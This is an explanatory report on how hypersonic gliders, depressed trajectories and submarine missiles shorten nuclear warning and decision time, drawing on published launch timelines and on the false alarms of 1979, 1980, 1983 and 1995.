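# Shorter warning of attack from hypersonic, orbital and drone weapons, and what it does to human checks on nuclear launch

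## What happens between a missile launch and the decision to fire back?

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a nuclear attack while the weapons are still on their way. The United States and the Soviet Union built satellites and radars for it during the Cold War, when each feared that the other's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) could destroy its own missiles on the ground. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. In that time, officers have to find out whether the warning is real, reach the head of state, get a decision and pass it to the launch crews.

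*Warning time* runs from the first sign that someone recognises as a possible attack to the first impact. *Attack assessment* establishes whether the attack is real, how large it is, where it came from and what it is aimed at. *Decision time* is the time a leader has left after that assessment before orders must go out. The sensors, communication links, command posts and procedures that support these steps make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 separate systems in the American network. Hypersonic missiles, weapons in orbit and drones may all shorten warning time, but how much decision time a leader loses depends on how those minutes are used today.

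### What satellites and radars detect

The first sign of a missile launch is the heat of the rocket's exhaust, which is bright in the infrared against the cold Earth. Satellites detect it about a minute after launch. From the plume, analysts work out the launch site, the type of booster and how it is climbing. Wright and Fetter (2026) note in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that the same clues let analysts quickly recognise an ordinary satellite launch. But the bright signal lasts only while the motors burn, which is four to seven minutes for a Russian ICBM, and the warheads then coast.

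Ground radars take over at that point. They bounce radio waves off the warheads, at ranges of 4,000 to 5,000 km for a missile on a typical path. The radars' view is blocked by the horizon, so they can detect the warheads only after these have climbed high enough, roughly ten minutes into the flight. A coasting warhead follows a predictable curve, so a radar track gives a much better forecast of the target.

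The United States has long required two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics to agree before it treats an attack as confirmed with high confidence. This rule is called *dual phenomenology*. A fault or natural phenomenon that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine allows the president to launch silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Saltini and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which the system triggers an alert only after two independent sensors have detected a threat. That is hard to reconcile with the published timelines, in which the president may be on the telephone before any radar contact. The accounts are consistent if the rule applies to the launch but not to the phone call.

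### The American timeline

The most detailed public account is Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which sets out the steps in responding to a Russian ICBM attack. Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, and the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic of firing on warning. Wright and Fetter base their table on his. Blair's account is one expert's reconstruction, and the process would surely be less orderly in a real attack.

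At minute 1 the satellites detect the plume, and the data go at once to duty teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack), Strategic Command (which runs the American nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's war room. Software raises the alert when the readings pass preset thresholds. The teams then have to decide whether to believe it, and by minute 4 they must report their confidence that North America is under threat as none, medium or high.

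If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and bring whichever advisers they can reach onto the call. The list includes the secretaries of defence and state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or his deputy, and regional commanders. Blair writes that some of them fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute, between minutes 9 and 10, to describe the threat and the response options, set out the consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and make a recommendation.

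Radar confirmation arrives at about minute 10 in Wright and Fetter's table, and by minute 15 according to Blair. The president hears the update and deliberates until about minute 17, then tells the war room which option to carry out. The war room checks the president's identity against secret codes. The launch protocol gives the secretary of defence no step in this sequence, as Blair (2020) points out in *Loose Cannons*.

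Between minutes 18 and 20, the war room sends the order, a message about half the length of a tweet, directly to the crews on land, at sea and in the air. The crews authenticate it, unlock the missiles and transmit the launch signals by minute 22. Mistakes are possible even at this stage; Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Once signalled, the silo missiles launch over five minutes in a pre-programmed sequence. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

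*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes the retired general Michael Hayden, who described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

### Where the thirty minutes go

Sorted by use, the minutes in Blair's account come out like this:

| Use of the time | Minutes after launch | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellite | 0–1 | 1 |
| Assessment by the warning teams | 1–4 | 3 |
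| Notifying the president, conference, briefing | 4–10 | 6 |
| **Deliberation** | **10–17** | **7** |
| Giving, sending and authenticating the order | 17–22 | 5 |
| Silo missiles leave | 22–27 | 5 |
| First enemy warheads land | 27–30 | 3 |

The time left to decide is 30 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 5 − 5 − 3 = 7 minutes, less than a quarter of the 30-minute flight.

Other estimates differ mostly because they cover different steps. In The Japan Times (2017), Blair gave the president at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. Wright and Fetter's figure of "as little as 20 minutes" covers the time from alerting the president to the first detonation, including sending the orders. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, allows 18 to 28 minutes for detection, assessment and decision combined. He subtracts only the launch procedure from the available time, about two minutes for silo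 missiles and twelve for submarine missiles.

Cutting the missile's flight time by a third, from 30 minutes to 20, eliminates the decision time. The satellites still need one minute and the warning teams three, crews take as long as before to check codes, and the salvo still takes five minutes. The fixed steps total 23 minutes, which is longer than the flight itself. Even if the last American missile left just as the first warhead landed, no time would be left to deliberate.

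The conference is the only step that could be shortened much. A president could take the first briefing without waiting for advisers and immediately pick a pre-planned option. That would save several minutes but leave out the people most likely to ask whether the report is true.

Wright and Fetter also consider a flight about ten minutes shorter, and they conclude that the United States would still have enough time to launch a response, so an attacker could not be confident of preventing one. This is consistent with the subtraction, because the order could still go out, but it would be given with very little thought.

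### Ordinary and depressed trajectories

The oldest way to shorten the flight is to send an existing kind of ballistic missile on a lower, faster path, called a *depressed trajectory*. A ballistic missile burns its motors for a few minutes and then coasts, and the path that takes the least energy is a high one. From Vypolzovo, the Russian ICBM field closest to Washington, Wright and Fetter calculate that the 7,500 km flight takes about 30 minutes on this high path, peaking at 1,370 km, and about 21 minutes on a depressed trajectory, peaking at about 300 km. To fly the lower path, the missile must be travelling at 7.2 km/s instead of 6.3 km/s when its motors stop, so it can carry only 80 per cent as much payload. A weapon in low orbit would save a little more time.

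A warhead on the lower path also stays below the radar's horizon for longer. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar can detect an object 1,370 km up from about 4,400 km away, but one 300 km up from only about 2,000 km. The radar confirmation, the second of the two that American doctrine requires, therefore comes later in a flight that is already shorter.

It is unclear how ready any country is to fire a long-range missile on a depressed path. Wright and Fetter estimate that on a 10,000 km flight with a peak of 340 km, a warhead would absorb 50% more heat than on the ordinary path, and the heat would have over five times as long to soak inwards. Neither Russia nor China is known to have tested a long-range missile on such a path. The United States flew a Trident II submarine missile on a depressed path in 2005, reportedly covering 2,200 km in 11 to 12 minutes, but a test over such a short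 range would reveal little about the heating on a long flight.

Submarines can shorten a missile's flight by moving closer to the target. Blair (2007) put the flight times facing both the United States and Russia at 12 to 30 minutes, so the half-hour timeline was always the favourable case. Ten minutes pass before the president's first briefing ends, so a 12-minute flight leaves two minutes for everything else. Submarines that come close to the American coast expose themselves to the forces that hunt them, which has limited the danger.

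### Launch on warning

Nearly all the haste in the timeline is needed for one option, *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any enemy warhead has exploded. American writers often call it "launch under attack". The alternative is to absorb the strike and retaliate afterwards, which requires a *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that can survive the attack.

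Silos make launching early attractive. A silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is, so a missile still inside when an accurate warhead arrives is probably lost. A leader who waits for certainty may therefore have fewer missiles to fire back, and an attacker who expects the silos to be empty has less reason to strike them. But a leader who launches early would be acting on sensor readings alone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

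Submarines on patrol face no such deadline, because the attacker cannot find them. In Blair's timeline, the American submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and each boat launches one missile every 15 seconds. But they still need an order, and someone must be alive to give it. According to Saltini and colleagues, about ten very-low-frequency radio stations broadcast continuously to submerged boats, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay orders if an attack knocks out the ground centres. Wright and Fetter find it extremely hard to imagine a strike that destroys most American nuclear forces, but they count only a handful of key command posts. Submarines therefore reduce the pressure to launch land-based missiles quickly, but leaders still face some pressure to decide before the warheads land.

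Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, points out that official American policy is not to rely on launch on warning, but the forces stay ready for it. The National Security Archive finds that the alert status of the Minuteman force did not change with the end of the Cold War, and Blair described the resulting procedure as "going to war by checklist". Lewis doubted that "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase for this, but shared the worry about how commanders would perform under such stress. Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time in the defence act for 2019. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who carried it out, record two separate fears, one of launching on a false warning and the other of miscalculating under pressure after a real attack.

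### Which states can do it

The United States and Russia have both had the option for decades, and Blair judged that Moscow faces similar deadlines. Britain and France keep no missiles in silos, so they have much less reason to want it.

China is the state whose approach is changing. For half a century it kept a small arsenal, stored its warheads apart from its missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A few minutes of warning were of no use to a state that planned to retaliate only after being hit (Gorgoń 2026, *Launch on warning*). That plan requires enough weapons to survive the first strike, which is in doubt. Modelling in *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that no more than two or three Chinese ICBMs would survive an American first strike, even with the new silo fields full, unless China fired them while under attack. The same analysis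 rates China's missile submarines as probably not survivable either, so China may lack the usual assurance that it could wait out an attack and still retaliate from the sea.

China's term for the alternative is "early warning counterstrike". The U.S. Department of Defense reports in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that China probably made progress towards it in 2024. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, close to the American figures. Large radars can then corroborate the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require, and they have probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift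 to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China now has all three elements of a rudimentary version: sensors, forces on alert and a fast enough command chain.

The satellite system is rudimentary. Gorgoń counts three to five satellites and warns that losing one could blind the whole system. Chinese practice may also weaken the two-sensor rule, which works only if someone can still compare the sensors' separate readings. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors, and optimism that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones.

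China says its no-first-use promise stands. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China still appears to adhere to it while probably adopting the new posture. Chinese sources disagree on whether the two are compatible. A 2013 military textbook treats a launch before impact as permissible, on the grounds that the enemy has already fired. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2019 that such a launch would break the promise. The textbook's reasoning holds only if the warning is correct, because a launch in response to a false alarm would be a first strike.

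Launch on warning also requires missiles that already carry warheads, and Kristensen (2026), who tracks nuclear arsenals, believes that China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage. He estimates that about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026, though with considerable uncertainty.

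## How were past false alarms caught, and how long did the checks take?

Duty officers regularly deal with ambiguous signals. After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" in 1979, which are calls between command posts about an odd reading. Another 78 conferences dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. If a threat looks possible, a *threat assessment conference* brings in more senior officers, and a *missile attack conference* brings in the president. Officers held four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and had never held a missile attack conference.

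Enough evidence survives to reconstruct four false alarms, two American and two Russian. No alarm has ever led to a launch, so nobody can compare the checks that worked with checks that failed, and worse cases may still be secret. Even the American record has gaps. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no log of false messages from its own equipment, although its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. The public learned of an alarm on 28 May 1980 only in 2012, from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

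### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A later National Security Archive posting gives the total as 1,400 missiles. The warning also went automatically to the Pentagon's war room and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs at the time.

The attack was a simulation that had entered the live system by mistake. Press reports blamed a wrongly loaded training tape. The U.S. Space Force instead describes a planned software test that used a simulated world war on an off-line backup system. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

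The size and pattern of the attack gave little reason for doubt, since the display had all the signatures of an all-out strike, according to Wright (2015), *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The doubts came from the raw data. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, explained the sequence in a memorandum to President Carter, which William Odom passed up to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, whose military assistant he was (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). SAC and the war room received some sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers, and within sixty seconds officers there noticed that it did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. NORAD's own staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute. Wright adds that they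 were in touch with the radar sites, and that relations with Moscow were calm enough for some scepticism from the start.

According to Brown, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may use different end points.

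By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright says that missile crews were put on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes of a "full alert". Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and on a point that Carter could easily check, although he was defending the system, which he called "fundamentally sound".

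Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the complaint had some merit. He wrote in a State Department (1979) memorandum that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the changing totals. The count at SAC jumped eighteen seconds later. It reached 200 and then, six minutes after the first display, 2,020. At twelve minutes, the war room's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

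Hart and Goldwater found that officers disbelieved these numbers because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC staff also telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of any launch.

The fault was in a 46-cent chip at NORAD, in equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

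Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the right people had recognised the false warning within two to three minutes. Closing the incident took far longer. According to NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the war room convened a display conference after 14 minutes and a threat assessment conference after 24, and ended the second after 32, by which time a real ICBM would have landed. Hart and Goldwater say the second conference was meant to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false, and stayed up for several hours.

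SAC acted fastest, and in less than two minutes it had sent bomber and tanker crews to start their aircraft's engines, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, and the crews could not have attacked without many further orders. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's command plane also taxied into position for take-off.

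Brzezinski probably came within a minute of waking President Carter that night. According to Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball places them in June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began before half past two in the morning and produced numbers made of twos and zeros, like the 2,200 Odom reported. If that is right, the doubts at the command posts took some time to reach the White House.

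After the alarm of 3 June, the command posts kept a secure voice line open so that officers could warn one another of a false display. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time. NORAD gave its formal assessment three and a half minutes after the first display, but SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

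### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command overnight at Serpukhov-15, the bunker where Soviet officers monitored their early-warning satellites. The satellites reported one incoming American missile, then another, until there were five. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, retelling a 1999 report in The Washington Post). The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the alert.

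Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the five reported missiles. Chatham House adds that he knew the Soviet warning system was patchy. It also suggests that he judged by intuition and may not have known how ambiguous the data were. If so, the orderly reasons given in later retellings are partly hindsight. The American alarms have official chronologies, but no comparable log of Petrov's decision is public.

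Specialists on Soviet forces dispute the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, which assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite report. In 1983 Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Moscow was building the means to launch while an attack was still in progress, but even that plan called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. On this view, the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command that prepared the forces for a launch order.

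Petrov was not the last check, because the computer automatically passed its alarm up the chain and at least three higher command centres had to assess it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, also questions the heroic version of the story, which it traces to Western media since 1993.

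But the people above Petrov were nervous. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Some senior officials feared that the West would attack under cover of NATO's autumn exercises. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, it would have reached people already inclined to believe it, and he could not know what they would do. His decision was correct and brave, but the evidence that he alone prevented a launch is weak.

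### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

In the false alarm of 25 January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile off the coast of Norway. Its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was a Black Brant XII rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 km, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Russia had received advance notice of the launch, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* reports that the message never made it up the chain of command.

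The object was real, so a second radar would not have helped much. Officers had to find out where it was going by tracking it until its path led away from Russia. They could also check the early-warning satellites, which still watched the American ICBM fields around the clock. The Nuclear Museum thinks President Boris Yeltsin could most likely see that no full-scale attack was under way, but says the exact sequence of events is unknown. A widely repeated claim that the tracking took eight of the ten minutes allowed for a decision appears in a blog, Daily Quiddity (2019), but no public log supports it.

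This alarm reportedly reached a higher level of command than the other three. Russian nuclear forces went on alert, and Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal for authorising a launch, for the first time. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. But according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig rates the incident "three out of 10" and suggests that the briefcase scene may have been staged a day later. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger at all. A former Russian diplomat says the alert did reach the briefcase, so it is not certain that the scene was staged.

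### The checks and the minutes they needed

Checks on smaller American alarms took minutes. In June 1978 officers needed seven minutes to trace a warning to a computer error in one radar system (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). In March 1980 Soviet forces test-fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the first estimate of where one might land included Alaska and part of Oregon. Five more minutes of tracking put the impact in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

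In the third alarm, on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening to NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer did not call in Brzezinski and Brown because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted impact time passed. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

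| Check | Where it helped | Time it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data behind the display | November 1979, June 1980 | Under 1 minute for first doubts |
| Call to another command | November 1979, June 1980 | About 3½ minutes to a formal answer on 6 June |
| Second sensor | October 1979, 1983 | About 10 minutes before radar can see an ICBM |
| Implausible size or pattern | June 1980, 1983 | Almost none |
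| Political context | November 1979 | None during the alarm |
| Waiting | October 1979, March 1980, 1995 | 5 minutes in March 1980; until predicted impact in October 1979 |

The fastest checks are also the easiest to fool. Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds. But the simulation behind the November 1979 alarm showed hundreds, and an attacker who wanted only to kill the leadership might send a few. In 1979, calm relations gave officers reason to doubt the warning. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. None of the four alarms came at the height of an open confrontation, so how well the checks work under that pressure is unknown.

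Whether there is time for the slower checks depends on the flight time of the reported weapon. In the next table, the 12-minute figure for submarine missiles is the lower end of Blair's range, and the 1995 figures come from the blog.

| Alarm | Minutes until judged false | Minutes of flight available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Under 6, or 8 | 12 (submarine missiles) |
| 3 June 1980 | 2–3 (32 to close) | 12 (submarine missiles) |
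| 26 September 1983 | No public log | About 30 (ICBMs) |
| 25 January 1995 | 8, poorly sourced | 10 (submarine missile) |

In Blair's timeline, sending the order and launching the silo missiles takes ten minutes. With a 30-minute flight, an eight-minute check leaves 12 minutes for the president to be briefed and decide. With a 12-minute flight, the same check leaves four minutes, less than the launch itself takes, so a president who insisted on the full check would have to give up launching the silo missiles on warning. Odom had drawn a similar conclusion by June 1980. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to back command posts and communications that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond "at a time of our choosing" rather than in the five or ten minutes NORAD could give him.

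## Do hypersonic missiles shorten the warning?

Hypersonic missiles get most of the blame for shrinking the half hour of warning that an ICBM's flight allows. Carrey, in *Speed Over Certainty*, an essay for the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, makes the usual claim that a Cold War ICBM gave about half an hour's warning and that this "could soon be less than ten minutes". Senior officers have said much the same. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2019 that a hypersonic weapon might arrive in half the 30 minutes a ballistic missile takes, or even less, "depending on where it is launched from". Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024), in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms-control project run from Hamburg, quote Hyten's answer and conclude that much of the alarm is unwarranted. They are mostly right about flight times,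 but a glider does leave less time for checking.

### Boost, glide and dive

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.6 km/s at the heights where these weapons fly. By that definition, ICBM warheads have been hypersonic for more than sixty years. The missile from Vypolzovo described earlier reaches 6.3 km/s on its ordinary path, about twenty times the speed of sound. The newer weapons can fly at such speeds inside the atmosphere for thousands of kilometres and steer along the way.

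Some hypersonic missiles are cruise missiles with air-breathing engines, and most of these have ranges of 1,000 km or less. The intercontinental type is the *hypersonic glide vehicle*, which has no engine of its own. Russia has deployed one, Avangard, on ICBMs since 2019.

In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) worked through such a flight using data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. A large rocket, much like an ICBM's, carries the glider above the atmosphere. The glider re-enters at 7.1 km/s, pulls up, and begins a nearly level glide about ten minutes after launch. By then it is 3,100 km from the launch site, 49 km up and travelling at 6.1 km/s. As it slows, it sinks into thicker air, which keeps it aloft. Near the target it rolls upside down so that its lift pulls it into a dive.

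The long glide costs speed, because a vehicle that generates lift also generates drag. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, estimated from Pentagon test data that the HTV-2 produced 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag. At 6 km/s the glider needs lift for only about 40 per cent of its weight, because it is moving fast enough for the Earth's surface to curve away beneath it. In a steady glide, the rate at which it slows is roughly

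a = (g − v²/r) ÷ 2.6

where g is gravity (about 9.7 m/s² at that height), v is the speed and r is the distance to the centre of the Earth. At 6 km/s the glider loses about 1.6 m/s every second. At 3 km/s it loses 3.2 m/s every second, because the curvature helps less and the wings must carry more. Tracy and Wright find that a glider starting at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. A ballistic warhead meets almost no air until the end of its flight.

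### How long the flight takes

Tracy and Wright gave the glider and the ballistic warhead the same mass and rocket to make the comparison fair. The first two columns of times below are figures that Fetter and colleagues take from this modelling. The last column follows from their remark that a warhead on a depressed trajectory arrives two to four minutes before the glider, with the larger gap at longer range.

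| Distance | Ballistic, ordinary path | Glider | Ballistic, depressed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 km | 25 min | 19 min | About 17 min |
| 8,500 km | 31 min | 28 min | About 24 min |

The glider arrives sooner than a missile on the ordinary path because it does not climb 1,000 km and come down again. Its advantage falls from six minutes to three as the distance grows and drag slows the glider. In Blair's timeline the fixed steps take 23 minutes, so at 8,500 km the glider would leave the president five minutes to deliberate instead of eight. That is a real loss, but the older depressed trajectory would leave only one minute.

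These numbers are for one experimental vehicle flying straight. Avangard's real performance is secret and may well be better. Wright and Fetter each worked on more than one of the studies, and the Deep Cuts brief takes its flight times from Tracy and Wright, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The claim of ten minutes fails for a simpler reason, though. An object in low orbit moves at 7.8 km/s. At that speed 8,500 km takes 18 minutes, even without counting the time needed to accelerate, and a glider is slower. No better glider design will bring the flight between Russia and the American missile fields under ten minutes. (A glider released from orbit, as in China's 2021 test, is a separate problem, because it may already be close when someone recognises it as a weapon.)

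Gliders save little time, so other motives may explain why three large states are paying for them. Tracy and Wright argue that the Pentagon's need to win support and money for its programmes encourages it to exaggerate what the weapons can do. That may explain some of the American enthusiasm. Fetter and colleagues offer a simpler motive for Russia and China, which is to evade American missile defences. The American interceptors that defend large areas hit warheads in space and cannot engage anything below about 100 km, because the heat of flying through air would blind their sensors. A glider at 40 to 50 km passes beneath their reach, which makes it useful even if it arrives no sooner.

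### What satellites can see

Hypersonic weapons are easy to detect at launch, because the rocket is as large and bright as an ICBM's and the same satellites monitor for both. Carrey also writes that these weapons are hard to detect, but that is not true at launch.

After that, the glider is easier to see from space than a ballistic warhead. A warhead coasting above the atmosphere is usually colder than 300 kelvin, about room temperature, while air friction heats a glider's skin to well over 1,000 kelvin. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light the hot glider emits and compared it with the sensitivity of two generations of American satellites.

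The older generation, the Defense Support Program, dates from the 1970s. Its satellites routinely detected Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which suggests a detection threshold of roughly 20 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the radiation sent in a given direction. A glider starting at 6 km/s stays brighter than that for 19 minutes, over about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer Space-Based Infrared System should be able to detect about 6 kilowatts per steradian, enough to follow the glider until it slows to 1.6 km/s. The glider could then travel at most another 400 km ahead or 200 km to the side, which still leaves a possible target area about the size of Pennsylvania.

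The second threshold comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite with plausible parts, because the real system's sensitivity is secret. The calculation also assumes a sensor directly overhead. Based on the physics, existing satellites can follow a glider for most of its flight, but a bright spot in the data becomes a warning only if software and officers recognise it as a glider. It is less certain how well crews would interpret the track in practice, and the United States is building new tracking satellites partly for this purpose.

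### What the radar loses

Ground radar detects a glider late because the glider stays below the horizon for so long. A radar at ground level can detect an object at height h from about √(2rh) away, where r is the radius of the Earth. For h = 40 km, this distance is about 710 km, and the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere extends it to about 800 km. A glider moving at 5 km/s covers 800 km in 160 seconds, so a radar beside the target would detect it less than three minutes before impact. Radars normally detect a high-flying ballistic warhead about 20 minutes before it lands, according to Wright and Fetter.

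A radar far in front of the target gives more warning. Fetter and colleagues worked out the most favourable case, a missile flying from the Russian base at Dombarovsky to the American ICBM field at Minot in North Dakota. Its path passes almost directly over the large American radar at Thule in Greenland. They assume that the president must give the launch order at least nine minutes before impact for all the silo missiles to launch in time.

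| Event | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 min | 1 min |
| Thule radar detects the weapon | 9 min | 18 min |
| Last moment for the launch order | 23 min | 20 min |
| Impact at Minot | 32 min | 29 min |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 14 min | 2 min |

The glider shortens the flight by three minutes, but it shortens the time for deciding on a *confirmed* attack by twelve. Later radar contact accounts for nine of those twelve minutes, and on any other route radar would detect the glider later still. The two minutes left for deciding assume that the last silo launches nine minutes after the president's decision. Blair allows ten, which would leave one minute.

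Officers and the president would not be idle until minute 18, because they would already have the satellite report. But the two-sensor rule bars them from launching the silo missiles until radar confirms the attack. Fetter and colleagues suggest that the United States might drop the radar requirement and instead accept two infrared detections, one of the rocket's plume and one of the glider's hot skin, perhaps from different satellite systems.

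This would be a weaker check, but perhaps still of some use. Sunlight on clouds triggered a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983 because it resembled missile launches. It would be much less likely to resemble an object crossing thousands of kilometres at the right speed for a quarter of an hour. But the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 started in the computers that handled the data, and a second set of satellites feeding the same computers would not have exposed those errors. It is also unknown whether Russia requires radar confirmation at all.

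Fetter and colleagues play down the danger because an attacker would need hundreds of gliders to threaten the 400 American silos. That is a good reason to doubt that such an attack will come soon, but it is less reassuring about false alarms. A computer fault can make any number of gliders appear on a screen, just as the 1979 simulation made hundreds of missiles appear.

### Where is it going, and what is it carrying?

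Satellites can still help officers establish that a glider attack is real, how large it is and where it came from, but a glider's target is much harder to predict than a ballistic missile's. A glider can turn from the moment it starts gliding, while some ballistic warheads can manoeuvre by up to hundreds of kilometres, but only in the last minute or so. Turning uses up lift, which reduces the glider's speed and range, but early in the flight it could still reach an enormous area.

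If Russia fired a hypersonic glider at an airfield during a conventional war, officers on the other side could see it coming but could not tell whether it was heading for the airfield, a command post or their early-warning radars. Fetter and colleagues worry that the officers would assume the worst. They might fire missiles they expect to lose, or try to destroy Russia's launchers before a second salvo arrives. The high price of gliders makes this worse, because an officer may reason that nobody would use such an expensive weapon on an ordinary target.

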